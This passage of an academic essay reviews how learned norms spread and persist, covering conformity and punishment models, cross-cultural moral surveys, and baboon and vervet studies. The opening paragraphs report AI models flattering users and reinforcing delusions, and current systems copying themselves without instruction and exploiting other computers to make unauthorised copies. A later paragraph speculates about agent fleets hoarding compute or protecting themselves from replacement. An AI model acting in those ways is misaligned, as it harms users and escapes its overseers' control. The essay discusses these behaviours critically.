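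Models also inherit differently from animals. An animal does not pass on what it learns through its genes, but a developer can copy a trained model with everything it has learned, or train a new one on its answers. According to a 2026 release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on Müller and colleagues' work, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits in this way and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* adds that such a system might find and incorporate code from elsewhere, much as bacteria take up genes from other lineages. In research on culture, this is called oblique and horizontal transmission. So even if later models showed a strong preference for survival, one could not assume that it had spread because it helped their predecessors survive, since each might have learned it from the same human texts.

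Heylighen argues that users reward agreement. He describes current models as submissive and sycophantic, meaning that they flatter users and confirm their existing beliefs, and he cites reports of people whose delusions grew worse as a chatbot encouraged them. This counts against the idea that the market now favours domineering machines. But Hendrycks had predicted such behaviour in 2023, when he argued that appearing useful would help a system spread whether or not it was useful. A model that gains users by telling them what they want to hear, while doing them some harm, is selfish in his broad sense of the word. Sycophancy therefore supports Heylighen on motives, since flattery requires no wish to survive, but it also supports Hendrycks on the limits of human selection, since people reward a trait that can harm them.

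Whether AI systems can already copy themselves is more contentious. In a 2026 letter to PNAS, Boudry argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the world was to dangerous evolution. They replied that current systems have replicated themselves without being explicitly instructed to, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They cite two preprints, not official safety evaluations, and concede that the behaviour is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Such experiments show what a system can do in conditions set up by the experimenters. To establish itself outside those conditions, a copy would also have to obtain computing power for long periods and avoid people who wanted to remove it.

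Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will not help regulators much until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want assessors to examine the whole system a model operates in, as well as the model's abilities. Copying alone would not cross a sensible threshold. Computer viruses have spread without their makers' supervision for decades, but most have not evolved, because their copies do not vary. A model that made exact copies of itself would be dangerous in the way a virus is. If it also altered its copies, and they passed the changes on, the versions hardest to remove would become more common.

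## Formal models of how learned norms spread and last

Researchers use mathematics to model how learned norms spread. They vary whom learners copy and who punishes whom, then work out which norms last. Few of these models include details of human bodies or brains, so they may also apply to other learners.

### Copying the majority

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the standard model of conformist transmission in 1985, and an online tutorial, *Model 5*, explains it. Each member of a new generation observes three randomly chosen members of the previous one and adopts one of two norms, A or B. If all three hold the same norm, the newcomer adopts it. If two hold A and one holds B, an unbiased learner would adopt A with probability 2/3, but a conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of the bias. If only one holds A, the conformist adopts it with probability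 1/3 − D/3.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the population holds A and D is 0.3. A newcomer observes three holders of A with probability 0.216, two with probability 0.432 and one with probability 0.288. The share in the next generation is therefore

0.216 × 1 + 0.432 × 0.767 + 0.288 × 0.233 ≈ 0.614

More generally, if p is the share that holds A now, its share in the next generation is

p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

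The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. In one generation, a population that starts at 0.60 rises to about 0.614, and one that starts at 0.40 falls to about 0.386. After ten generations they are at about 0.83 and 0.17, and after twenty at about 0.99 and 0.01. The learners are the same in both populations, and neither norm is more useful or attractive than the other. A visitor who arrived after the twentieth generation would find two societies with opposite moral codes and might wrongly attribute them to a difference in ancestry or environment.

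If exactly half the population holds a norm, that share stays the same until chance tips it one way or the other. For more than two norms, Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022) prove in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* that a conformist population converges on whichever norm was most common at the start, even if it lacked a majority. If 40 per cent hold one norm, 35 per cent a second and 25 per cent a third, the first takes over.

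Conformity alone would also eliminate every new norm, since a new norm starts with few followers. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, therefore combine it with a tendency to copy successful people. In their model, the share holding a norm changes in each round of learning by

Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)d + α(2p − 1)]

Here d is how much better off the norm's followers are than other people, on a scale from −1 to 1, and α is the weight learners give to conformity. If α is 0.2, a rare norm spreads only if d is above 0.25. If α were 0.5 or more, no rare norm could spread, however useful, so Henrich and Boyd assume that the true value is lower.

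### Punishment can stabilise useless norms

When people copy those who are successful, a norm that leaves its followers worse off tends to decline, but punishment can make breaking the norm worse than following it. Suppose that following a norm lowers a villager's payoff by 2. If she breaks it, each of 20 others punishes her with probability 0.3, and each punishment lowers her payoff by 1. Her expected loss from punishment is 20 × 0.3 × 1 = 6, so she does better to comply.

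This calculation doesn't depend on what the norm requires. It might oblige everyone to spend a day clearing the irrigation ditch, which gives the village more food, or carrying a heavy stone round the village, which helps nobody. Either way, a villager who stops complying saves 2 and loses 6. The extra food gives her little reason to help clear the ditch, because one person's absence hardly affects the harvest. In Henrich and Boyd's equations, the benefit of cooperation cancels out when they compare a cooperator with a defector in the same group.

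Punishment protects a norm only when enough people enforce it. If six of the 20 were willing to punish, the expected penalty would be 1.8, less than a person would gain by breaking the norm. Someone who invented the stone-carrying rule could not impose it alone. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which collective punishment also works only if enough members take part.

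Boyd and Richerson (1992) showed that punishment allows cooperation, or any other behavior, to evolve. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* explains that punishers in this model target both people who break the norm and people who follow it but fail to punish. In *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, Gintis (2001) similarly found that a population can stably hold norms that make both individuals and the group worse off.

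Punishing non-punishers is meant to keep punishment from dying out. Punishing takes effort and may provoke a fight, so a villager who clears the ditch but leaves punishment to others does slightly better than one who does both. If people copy the successful, punishers should gradually disappear, and the norm with them. Punishing shirkers still leaves the question of who will punish the people who don't punish them.

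Henrich and Boyd's answer is that punishers have little to do when nearly everyone complies. Without punishment, conformity could sustain costly cooperation in their model only if α were above 0.5. To sustain punishment at level i, where level 1 is punishing defectors and level 2 is punishing people who fail to do that, α needs to exceed only about

(eφ/ρ)(Ne)^(i−1)

where e is the chance that someone breaks the norm by mistake, N is the size of the group, φ is the cost of punishing and ρ is the cost of being punished. With 20 people, a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, and punishment that costs the punisher half as much as the offender, the required weight is 0.005 at the first level, 0.001 at the second and 0.0002 at the third. However weak conformity is, at some level it outweighs the tiny saving from not punishing. People at that level keep those at the level below in line, and so on down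 to the original norm.

Conformity can also sustain a norm when the penalty for breaking it is too small to do so alone. By Henrich and Boyd's formula, a norm whose expected penalty is only four-fifths of the cost of complying still lasts if α is above about 0.17. They suggest this may help explain why Americans pay more tax than they would from fear of punishment alone.

The weakest assumption is that people punish any behavior that breaks the local rule. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions whether real people punish cooperators who merely fail to punish, and notes that Boyd and Richerson had already found substantial cooperation in a model without this assumption. Wolff's model in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation* lets offenders retaliate. Punishment can still increase cooperation in this model, but it cannot keep everyone cooperating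 when mutation keeps introducing new strategies.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, objects that people seem to evaluate their group's norms and reshape them to suit their own interests, rather than adopt them unquestioningly. The stone-carriers are trapped only as long as each decides alone. If they can meet and agree to stop punishing, each can save 2 at once. So the models show that a useless norm can persist among people who do not coordinate to change it, and we should expect fewer such norms where people can discuss their rules openly.

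### Selection among groups

If both norms are stable, punishment cannot explain why more villages would clear ditches than carry stones. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that in their model, a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable. Like Chudek and Henrich, they use cultural group selection to explain why cooperative groups became common.

Suppose the ditch brings each villager a benefit of 5. The ditch-clearers then gain 3 each, while the stone-carriers lose 2 each. The richer village can feed more children, so its population may grow faster. It can also supply a larger army and may conquer its neighbour. Or the stone-carriers may notice that people in the other village live better and begin to copy them. Henrich and Boyd report that, in other work by Boyd and Richerson, such copying could spread a beneficial norm fairly quickly from one group through a whole population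 of groups.

All of this requires groups that hold different norms, differences that last, and either competition or copying between groups. Migration can erode the differences. If newcomers without the norm replace 2 per cent of a village in every generation, and the young then learn by the conformity equation with D at 0.3, the norm settles at about 94 per cent. At 4 per cent replacement, it eventually dies out. Punishment would make the norm more robust, because newcomers would face penalties for keeping their old ways.

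Genes have no such protection, since a migrant passes hers on whatever her neighbours do. Henrich and Boyd therefore doubt that selection among genetically different groups explains human cooperation. They think people have moved between groups too often for the groups to stay different enough genetically. Researchers can check this by measuring how much groups differ in genes and in culture.

Conformity preserves differences between groups, but it can also help a harmful practice spread. In Wakano's *Spatial dynamics of costly spite and cooperation by conformist transmission*, people interact with and learn from those near them. When conformity is strong, cooperation does worse, and people evolve to harm others even though doing so leaves them worse off themselves. This does not happen in the model without conformity.

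Where cooperative norms take hold, they may alter the drives of the people who live under them. Henrich and Boyd consider a gene that makes its carriers slightly less likely to break a norm by mistake. In a population that already punishes breaches, carriers suffer fewer penalties, so under most conditions the gene spreads. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm explains conscience in a similar way, as Pereira summarises in *Machine Ethics*. In his account, bands of armed hunters punished bullies who took what they wanted, and people who could restrain themselves left more descendants. In both accounts, enforcement comes before the moral drive, as it does in Barkow's society that bred only from conformists.

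Henrich and Boyd argue that if a group cooperates in fishing but not in war, a gene for cooperating in general would lead its carriers to take risks in battle that nobody else takes. Selection might then favour people who learn the local rules accurately over people who are simply kind.

### Choosing partners

Other theorists think selection favoured one kind of norm, fairness, before culture or punishment stabilised it. Pereira attributes this view to Nicolas Baumard. As humans came to depend more on one another's help, they had to compete for partners, and those who shared the gains fairly attracted more of them. On this account, cooperation gave rise to morality and could start without anyone enforcing moral rules.

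In a simple example, two hunters can catch 10 units of meat together, but only 2 each if they hunt alone. If neither can find another partner, the bolder hunter can demand 7, because the other still does better with 3 than with 2. If the other hunter can easily find someone who will split the catch equally, she will leave, and the bolder one will be back to 2. If she loses 1 unit by switching partners, he can keep up to 6. The easier it is to change partners, the closer the split comes to equal.

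The result depends on both hunters having similar alternatives. A man with the only boat on the lake could demand more than half the fish, and people would still want to work with him. Partner choice therefore gives powerful people no reason to be fair to people they don't need.

Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, also find that selection favours a particular moral content, though their model concerns how people meet rather than whom they reject. If people with similar preferences are even slightly more likely to interact, selfishness is unstable. The preferences that last give some weight to what would happen if others acted in the same way, and the weight matches the strength of the tendency for similar people to meet. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's payoff by 2 and raises the other person's by 3. Two people who both help each gain 1, and someone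 with these preferences will help if she gives that outcome a weight above two-thirds. Her reasoning resembles Kant's test, but the weight she gives it depends on how strongly her ancestors tended to meet like-minded people.

Experiments support part of the partner-choice account. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* reports that people cooperated much more when others could choose partners by reputation, in both smaller and larger groups. It also notes that in computer simulations, reputation-based cooperation evolves less easily as groups grow. The participants were modern people who already had norms about fairness, so these results cannot show that partner choice came before those norms.

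The two kinds of model can both be right about humans. Partner choice might explain why people in many places resent an unequal split between equals, while conformity and punishment explain why neighbouring peoples forbid different foods. The models' predictions differ for a species that learned norms but could never choose its partners. Partner-choice models give no particular reason to expect fairness in such a species, but punishment could still stabilise a norm of fairness, or any other norm.

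### Other species and machine populations

The conformity equation applies to any population whose members are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that sticklebacks do so when choosing between feeders, great tits when opening puzzle boxes and female fruit flies when choosing mates. They also describe a dispute over whether some population data that look like conformity have other causes, so D needs careful measurement in any species, including ours. If D is negative, learners prefer rare norms, so no single norm takes over. If each learner also observes many others, the norms' shares may rise and fall in cycles or chaotically.

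If aliens learned by conforming to the majority, their norms could depend on which ones happened to become common first. Over a long period, though, selection among groups would favour norms that helped groups last or grow, as with the frontier settlements that keep teaching expansion. Survival and expansion would then return as goals taught through norms. How strongly they return depends on how groups compete. Conquest favours norms that help groups win wars, while copying favours norms whose followers look successful, which might include having few children and spending more on each.

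The same could happen among artificial agents. Richerson et al. (2003) use the term group selection for selection on heritable variation at any level above the individual, which could include fleets of agents that different companies run. Suppose agents in each fleet learn from one another's records, and one fleet has come to share computing power while another hoards it. If companies copy whichever fleet finishes more work, its norm will spread. If they keep whichever fleet is hardest to replace, norms that protect the fleet will spread instead. But if one developer retrains every fleet on the same data each month, the differences between fleets disappear and selection among them stops.

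The punishment models rely more on assumptions about human nature. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, start from evidence that people punish non-cooperators even when they will never meet them again. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, consider the hypothesis that many humans are predisposed to do this even when it leaves them worse off. If that predisposition evolved, human norms depend on a drive to enforce them, which an alien species or a language model might lack. Punishment must also make its target worse off, and an artificial agent may lose nothing when other agents rebuke it, unless its operators use the rebukes to decide which agents to keep. Researchers can test whether groups of language models punish one another and whether this changes their conduct.

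Henrich and Boyd's chain of punishers also assumes small groups and rare mistakes. In a group of 1,000 agents that each make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, somebody is nearly always breaking the norm, so further levels of punishment no longer reduce the burden on punishers by much. Weak conformity might still sustain the first level, but only if agents can observe what so many others do.

The models also treat learners as separate individuals who copy one habit at a time, as humans must. A developer can copy a whole program, so a million agents may hold the same norm from the start without any conformity or punishment. They may also share a mistake, whereas Henrich and Boyd assume that mistakes are independent and rare. Agents that operators assign to tasks cannot leave an unfair partner, so partner choice would operate among them only if their operators let them refuse work.

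## Observations of human societies and social animals

According to the conformity model, neighbouring groups with the same genes and similar surroundings can settle on opposite norms. Researchers cannot set up that comparison among human societies, but neighbouring peoples and animals that change groups provide approximate versions of it. If conduct differs between groups that have interbred for centuries, or changes when an individual joins another group, ancestry is unlikely to be the reason. A shared drive becomes more plausible when societies that have had little contact behave the same way, although they can also learn the same lesson from the same problem.

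### Neighbouring peoples

Henrich and Boyd doubted that neighbouring human groups differ enough genetically for selection among them to explain cooperation. To check this, researchers need to measure genetic and cultural differences on the same scale. A common choice is Fst, the fraction of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them.

Suppose that in two villages of equal size, 90 per cent of people in one and 10 per cent in the other believe that thieves deserve a beating. The overall share is 50 per cent, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each village is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance between them is 0.4² = 0.16. Fst, the share of the total variance that lies between the villages, is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. If a gene variant makes up 55 per cent of the copies in one village and 45 per cent in the other, the same calculation gives an Fst of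 0.01. Selection between the villages could therefore act much more strongly on the norm than on the gene. However, a high Fst does not prove that people learned the norm, since the belief may be more common in one village because there is more to steal there.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested a related prediction in Kenya. If competition between culturally different groups has shaped cooperation, people should cooperate more readily with outsiders whose norms resemble their own. Handley and Mathew recorded the moral beliefs and willingness to cooperate of 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. The more similar two groups were culturally, the more willing their members were to cooperate with each other.

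Cultural group selection predicts this finding, but the cause could also run the other way, because groups that trade and intermarry tend to grow alike. People may also trust those whose reactions they can predict, whether or not their ancestors competed as groups. The finding is harder to reconcile with a drive to help people in general, but it fits a drive to help those who seem familiar, in which case teaching would determine who they are.

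Comparisons between distant societies are less useful for this purpose. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021), a review of research on moral judgement, lists history, religion, kinship structure and markets among the influences on a society's moral system. Two societies on different continents usually differ in all of these, as well as in climate and ancestry.

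### Young children

A drive to share might appear before children learn the local rules. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which three- and five-year-olds from seven cultural groups divided six or seven pieces of food between themselves and the experimenter. In four of the groups, the most common response was to keep everything. Children became less selfish with age in several groups but not all. When the items were more valuable, children of both ages were overwhelmingly selfish in every group but one.

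These results count against a strong early drive to share with strangers, but they don't show that sharing comes from teaching, because inherited traits can appear late, as beards do. Children also have little reason to share food with the adult who hands it out, since she plainly has more. It would be better evidence of teaching if children everywhere came to behave more like the adults around them, becoming more generous in some societies and less generous in others.

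Helping may appear more uniformly across cultures than sharing does. *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (Zeidler, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that children in all six cultures helped one another, but in different ways. Theorists of gene–culture coevolution would expect children to share a readiness to help but express it in locally specific ways.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

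The broadest evidence that human moralities resemble one another comes from ethnographies, the accounts that anthropologists write after living among a people. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used them in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* to test the theory that moral rules, whether evolved or invented, exist because they help people cooperate. They used game theory to predict that people everywhere would consider seven behaviours good: helping kin, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting other people's property. Bravery and deference count as cooperation because they can settle a conflict without a fight. If two men want the same field and one is clearly stronger, both avoid injury when the weaker one gives way.

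Curry and colleagues studied 60 societies, from six regions of the world, using the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. Each society has at least 1,200 pages of reliable description and was studied by an ethnographer who knew the language and stayed for more than a year. Anthropologists working for the archive had already labelled passages about ethics and norms, and keyword searches found more, for a total of 3,460 paragraphs. Coders then decided whether each paragraph showed that the people it described thought any of the seven behaviours good or bad.

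"Is It Good to Cooperate?" found 962 moral judgements of cooperative behaviour in ethnographic records of 60 societies, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not afraid of the owner. Seven other passages about the Chuuk approved of respect for property.

This shows that approval is widespread, but not where it comes from. Farming peoples worldwide save seed for the next season, and nobody supposes that they inherited a drive to do so. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that the study makes no specific claims about which moral judgements are innate, learned or reached by choice. Curry and colleagues reply that the theory does lead to such claims if one assumes that some of the underlying mechanisms are innate. Morality in each of the seven areas should then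 be moderately heritable and depend on distinct brain structures, but counting approving passages cannot test those predictions.

### Whether the coders could have found a counterexample

The coders had a separate mark for behaviour that people considered wrong, shameful or forbidden, so they could have recorded a society that despised bravery or loyalty. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had marked as relevant. The coders initially agreed on 87 per cent of their decisions, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because most answers were "no judgement here". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders disagreed about whether a passage contained a moral judgement, but never about whether a judgement was favourable or unfavourable.

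Other features of the method made counterexamples harder to find. The first two coders had helped write the study, and they chose which passages the third coder saw. The mere appearance of the phrase "property rights" counted as approval of respecting property. The code for property required only that people not steal from their own group, so a people who admired raiding their neighbours would not count against the theory.

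Gaps in the ethnographies are another difficulty. The coders found judgements about dividing disputed resources in only nine societies, partly because they excluded ordinary sharing. If 28 per cent of all societies disapproved of such division, a random sample of nine would have about a 5 per cent chance of including none of them. The coders found judgements about property in 54 societies, and a random sample of that size would be about equally likely to miss a disapproving minority of about 5 per cent. The study therefore gives much better evidence about property than about fairness.

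Revenge is the clearest example of the problem of interpretation. Curry and colleagues count it as a form of reciprocity, and all 151 of their judgements about reciprocity were favourable. Yet an earlier survey that they cite found that people considered vengeance by kin groups legitimate in only 90 of 168 societies, and a moral duty in 38. The two surveys used different samples and definitions, so they may not conflict. But under the theory, people can also condemn a cooperative behaviour when it interferes with wider cooperation, and Curry and colleagues had the impression that in some societies the wish for group solidarity outweighed the duty of revenge. A defender of the theory can explain almost any condemnation in this way. Bloom asks what would falsify the theory, and mentions anarchists who reject deference and utilitarians who deny special duties to kin. Curry and colleagues answer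 that they looked for such views and found none, so people who hold them must be unusual.

The study also couldn't measure how much of morality lies outside the seven behaviours, because the coders counted only those. Bloom mentions rules about sex and the treatment of the dead. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add the Indian rule against killing cows, which they say has led to overgrazing and hunger. If they are right about its effects, the rule resembles the stone-carrying rule, which punishment can sustain even though it helps nobody.

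### Agreement on values, disagreement on their order

Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value, but their impression was that societies ranked the values differently, some putting family above group and others the reverse. The philosopher David Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness rather than their fathers when the two conflict.

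Seven values can be ranked in 5,040 ways, though most societies probably don't have one fixed ranking, and many of the possible rankings may be unworkable. An observer who knew only that a people approved of all seven could not predict whether a witness would testify against his brother. If an evolved drive supplies the values and culture ranks them, culture determines the outcome of most hard cases.

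People who share a value can still disagree about what it requires. Curry and colleagues cite economic games by Joseph Henrich and others, in which players in many societies settled on equal shares without being told to. But Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other to earn a sum of money. Both accepted that the division should be fair, but each thought the split that paid them more was fairer. The player who had worked more favored dividing the money in proportion to work, while the other favored an equal split.

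### Counting words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to the rest of the archive by counting words by computer. They compiled lists of words and phrases for each of the seven values, such as "clan" for family, "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "split the difference" for fairness, and expanded them with a database of related words. They then calculated what percentage of the words in each paragraph came from each list, using 9,653 paragraphs labelled as ethics from 256 societies.

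To check the method, they compared its results with the hand coding for the original 60 societies. The word count was right about 80 per cent of the time on whether a paragraph contained a given value. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most paragraphs contained none. For family, the hand coders had found the value in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The computer found 110 of these, but it also marked 469 others by mistake. A program that always answered "no" would have been right 94 per cent of the time, though it would have found nothing. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that their method generally overestimates how common the values are, although for property it gave a lower figure than the hand coding:

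| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Word count, same 60 | Word count, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The figures for bravery are not quite comparable because the word lists also covered generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the overestimate should be about the same for the 196 new societies as for the original 60, because word frequencies were similar in both. If so, the values are about equally common in both sets.

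A word count is poorly suited to finding counterexamples, because a paragraph in which people mock a man for his loyalty to his clan can contain many of the same words as one in which they praise him. The passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves are therefore the most informative part of the study, and they include several apparent exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa "attach no value to fighting" and that their heroes are healers. Another reported that the Navajo have no idea of a moral obligation to return a gift, though a different ethnographer had described them as careful to repay every debt. Some Pashtun encourage their children to steal and regard a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance.

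Alfano and colleagues interpret these as cases where one of the seven values outweighs another. That works for the Pashtun, who seem to admire the thief's daring. It is less convincing for the !Kung, since the passage describes them as having no ideal of physical courage in combat, rather than ranking it below another value. A defender could reply that the !Kung may admire courage in other settings, such as hunting. The !Kung were not among the original 60 societies.

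### How far moral concern extends

People also tend to judge a harmful act less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority approved of it. Researchers call this tendency moral parochialism. Earlier studies had found it in several Western societies and a number of small-scale ones. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports roughly equal levels of it in Seoul and Los Angeles, although Koreans mostly blamed wrongdoing on the wrongdoer's situation and Americans blamed it on the wrongdoer's character.

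The study treats this as support for an evolved mechanism, and the contrast between the two findings helps its case, because if culture had simply made the two populations alike, one might expect their explanations to match as well. But children in both cities learn that courts, newspapers and parents care more about local offences than distant ones, so learning could produce the same pattern. An inherited tendency would also explain little about any particular rule, since it would make people care less about distant theft and distant blasphemy alike, whatever their code said about either.

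### The baboons of Forest Troop

In his comment on the survey by Curry and colleagues, Gintis writes that humans change the rules of their societies, whereas the genomes of other animals fix the rules of theirs. Evidence from a troop of olive baboons in Kenya makes the second claim doubtful. In *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, Sapolsky and Share (2004) describe how Forest Troop lost nearly half its adult males. In the early 1980s, some of the troop's males went every morning to the rubbish pit of a tourist lodge, where they competed with another troop for food. These males were more aggressive than those that stayed away. In 1983 tuberculosis spread from infected meat in the pit, and over the next three years it killed all of these males and no other member of Forest Troop.

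The deaths alone explain why the males that survived the outbreak were milder. But male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence, and by 1993 none of those survivors remained. Every adult male in Forest Troop had joined since 1986, yet the troop was still unusually peaceful.

Sapolsky and Share compared ten males in Forest Troop in 1993–96 with 31 males in another troop about 50 kilometres away and with 19 males who had lived in Forest Troop before the outbreak. Overall rates of aggression were similar, but the 1993–96 Forest Troop males fought more with rivals of nearly equal rank and less with females or much weaker males. They also groomed females, and were groomed by them, more than males in the other troop. Low-ranking males in Forest Troop had raised stress hormone levels before the outbreak but not in 1993–96. Injections of a drug that causes anxiety made low-ranking males more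 anxious in the other troop but not in Forest Troop.

Sapolsky and Share considered several explanations for why Forest Troop's males stayed mild. Genes are unlikely to have carried the behaviour from one set of males to the next, because the newcomers came from various surrounding troops. Mild males might have preferred to join a mild troop, but newcomers to Forest Troop attacked and displaced females as often as newcomers elsewhere. The troop also had about two females for every male, which could have reduced competition for mates. But in five published studies of troops with ratios at least as high, the available measures of behaviour were closer to those of ordinary troops than to Forest Troop's.

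The residents did not seem to teach the newcomers either. The researchers found no sign that females were friendlier to a newcomer in the 20 minutes after he had been friendly, or less friendly after he had been aggressive. Resident males did not attack a newcomer more often after he had been aggressive. But females in Forest Troop did groom new males much sooner, regardless of how the males behaved. Sapolsky and Share suggest that the newcomers either copied how resident males behaved or became less aggressive because females treated them well.

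This evidence comes from one troop with only five newcomers, compared with 12 elsewhere. With so few animals, a modest tendency to punish aggression could easily go unnoticed. Females stay in the troop they were born in, so some of those who groomed the newcomers had probably lived through the outbreak. If so, their habits would have lasted without one female passing them on to another.

The troop's mildness is better described as a social habit that newcomers acquire than as a transmitted norm in the sense used here, because nobody seems to have enforced it. The lack of enforcement would make it fragile. Sapolsky and Share note that an aggressive male could exploit the others' tolerance and perhaps destroy it, whereas in the models with punishment, breaking the rule would leave such a male worse off.

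### Moving animals between species

Sapolsky and Share also mention two experiments that come closer to moving an infant between villages. Young rhesus monkeys housed with stumptail macaques, a more conciliatory species, adopted the stumptails' style. And when researchers moved female baboons between olive and hamadryas groups, which have different social structures, the females adopted the structure of their new group within hours. Such a fast change may owe more to how the new neighbours treated the females than to any rule they learned, but it shows that members of a species can adopt a way of living other than their usual one.

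A learned arrangement can also be mistaken for a genetically inherited one. *Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source* reports that a female macaque's rank predicts her newborn daughter's future rank almost with certainty. The daughter learns whom she can defeat by finding out when her mother and sisters will come to her aid. In experiments that removed this support, dominant females lost their positions.

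### Vervet monkeys and coloured maize

Van de Waal, Borgeaud and Whiten (2013), in *Potent Social Learning and Conformity Shape a Wild Primate's Foraging Decisions*, created local food customs among wild vervet monkeys in South Africa and observed how newcomers behaved. They gave each of four groups (109 animals in all, according to Scientific American's *Animal culture*) a box of blue maize and a box of pink maize. For two groups, they had soaked the blue maize with bitter aloe leaves, and for the other two, they had soaked the pink maize. The monkeys learned to avoid the bitter colour. Months later, the researchers offered both colours without aloe.

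Infants who had never tasted either colour ate the one their mothers ate. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study 4* reports that ten males moved between groups with opposite preferences, and all but one switched to the local colour. The males that switched had learned in their old groups to avoid the colour they now ate.

Genes cannot easily explain this. *Integrating culture into primate conservation* notes that neighbouring vervet groups form a single genetic population and live in overlapping areas with similar ecology, yet behave differently in several ways. In the maize experiment, the researchers created the difference themselves.

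The males may not have been conformists in the technical sense, since they may have copied the majority only in proportion to its size. If 95 per cent of the residents eat pink, a newcomer who copies one resident at random will eat pink 95 per cent of the time. Such copying would produce about nine switches out of ten, as observed. To detect a conformist bias, researchers would have to observe newcomers in more evenly divided groups.

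Other experiments with vervets suggest different rules for copying. *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning* followed two groups as they learned to open peanuts. The monkeys mainly adopted the technique that worked best and those that high-ranking animals used, with only weak evidence that they favoured the most common one. *Similarity in Food Cleaning Techniques within Matrilines in Wild Vervet Monkeys* found that mothers were probably the most important models, and found no evidence of conformity. A male that adopts the habits of a new group may therefore be copying its high-ranking members, whose habits match the majority's, rather than the majority itself.

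In *Resilience of experimentally-seeded dietary traditions in wild vervets*, van de Waal, van Schaik and Whiten describe a further test, which arose when two small parties led by low-ranking females split off from the largest group, six animals in 2012 and three in 2013. High-ranking females had often kept them away from the preferred maize, so they had eaten the other colour and learned that it was no longer bitter. When the researchers tested the new groups, at least seven months after each split, the females had both colours to themselves but ate only the one their old group preferred.

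The usual explanation of copying is that others know something useful, such as which food is safe. These females already knew that both colours were safe, so van de Waal, van Schaik and Whiten suggest that conformity may also have a social motive. More simply, the females may have disliked the bitter colour since the training sessions, and eaten it later only because they could not get the other. Both parties also came from the same group, so the colour preference of that one group accounts for both results.

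Whichever explanation is right, the females kept to the preference when no higher-ranking animal was there to enforce it. That makes it a durable habit, but a norm in the full sense also involves other animals objecting when one of the group breaks it. A researcher could look for this by training one monkey to eat the unpopular colour in front of the others and recording whether they threaten or avoid that monkey more than before.

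### From one planet to others

All of these societies and animals share ancestors, which limits what we can infer about aliens from their similarities. The 60 societies provide up to 60 data points on whether humans respect property, or somewhat fewer because societies borrow from one another, but only one on whether intelligent species do. If only one intelligent species in ten had any norm against theft, there would still be a 10 per cent chance that the only species available for study was among them, and surveying a thousand human societies would not reduce that chance.

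Baboons and vervets add little to the evidence from humans, since they are also primates that live in groups and raise their young slowly. Distantly related animals that developed the same conduct independently would be better evidence. Curry and colleagues cite evidence that many species recognise prior possession and many cooperate conditionally. When distantly related animals settle disputes in the same way, the structure of the dispute is a more likely explanation than common descent, and aliens who competed for territory would face disputes with the same structure. This helps predict what aliens would do, but not whether they would think it right.

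Differences within a species are more informative, because one clear case is enough to show what is possible. An ethnographer of the Mapuche in South America described physical bravery as their chief virtue, while the !Kung attach no value to fighting. Unless some unknown genetic difference explains the contrast, humans with much the same genes can come to hold either view. The contrast could still come from a drive to admire courage when enemies are near, since the Mapuche fought Spanish armies for generations. The neighbouring groups that Chudek and Henrich describe are stronger evidence for learning, because they have the same ecology and technology but cooperate in different tasks.

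Such cases show how far learning can move norms at a minimum. It could possibly move them further, because anthropologists have described only codes that some society developed and lived by. An alien species' norms might vary less than human norms do if its inherited leanings were stronger, or more if they were weaker. A language model that learns from human writing could in principle acquire either the Mapuche or the !Kung view, and which one it favours may depend on whose writing makes up most of its training text.

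## Experiments that select for behaviour in animals, robots and programs

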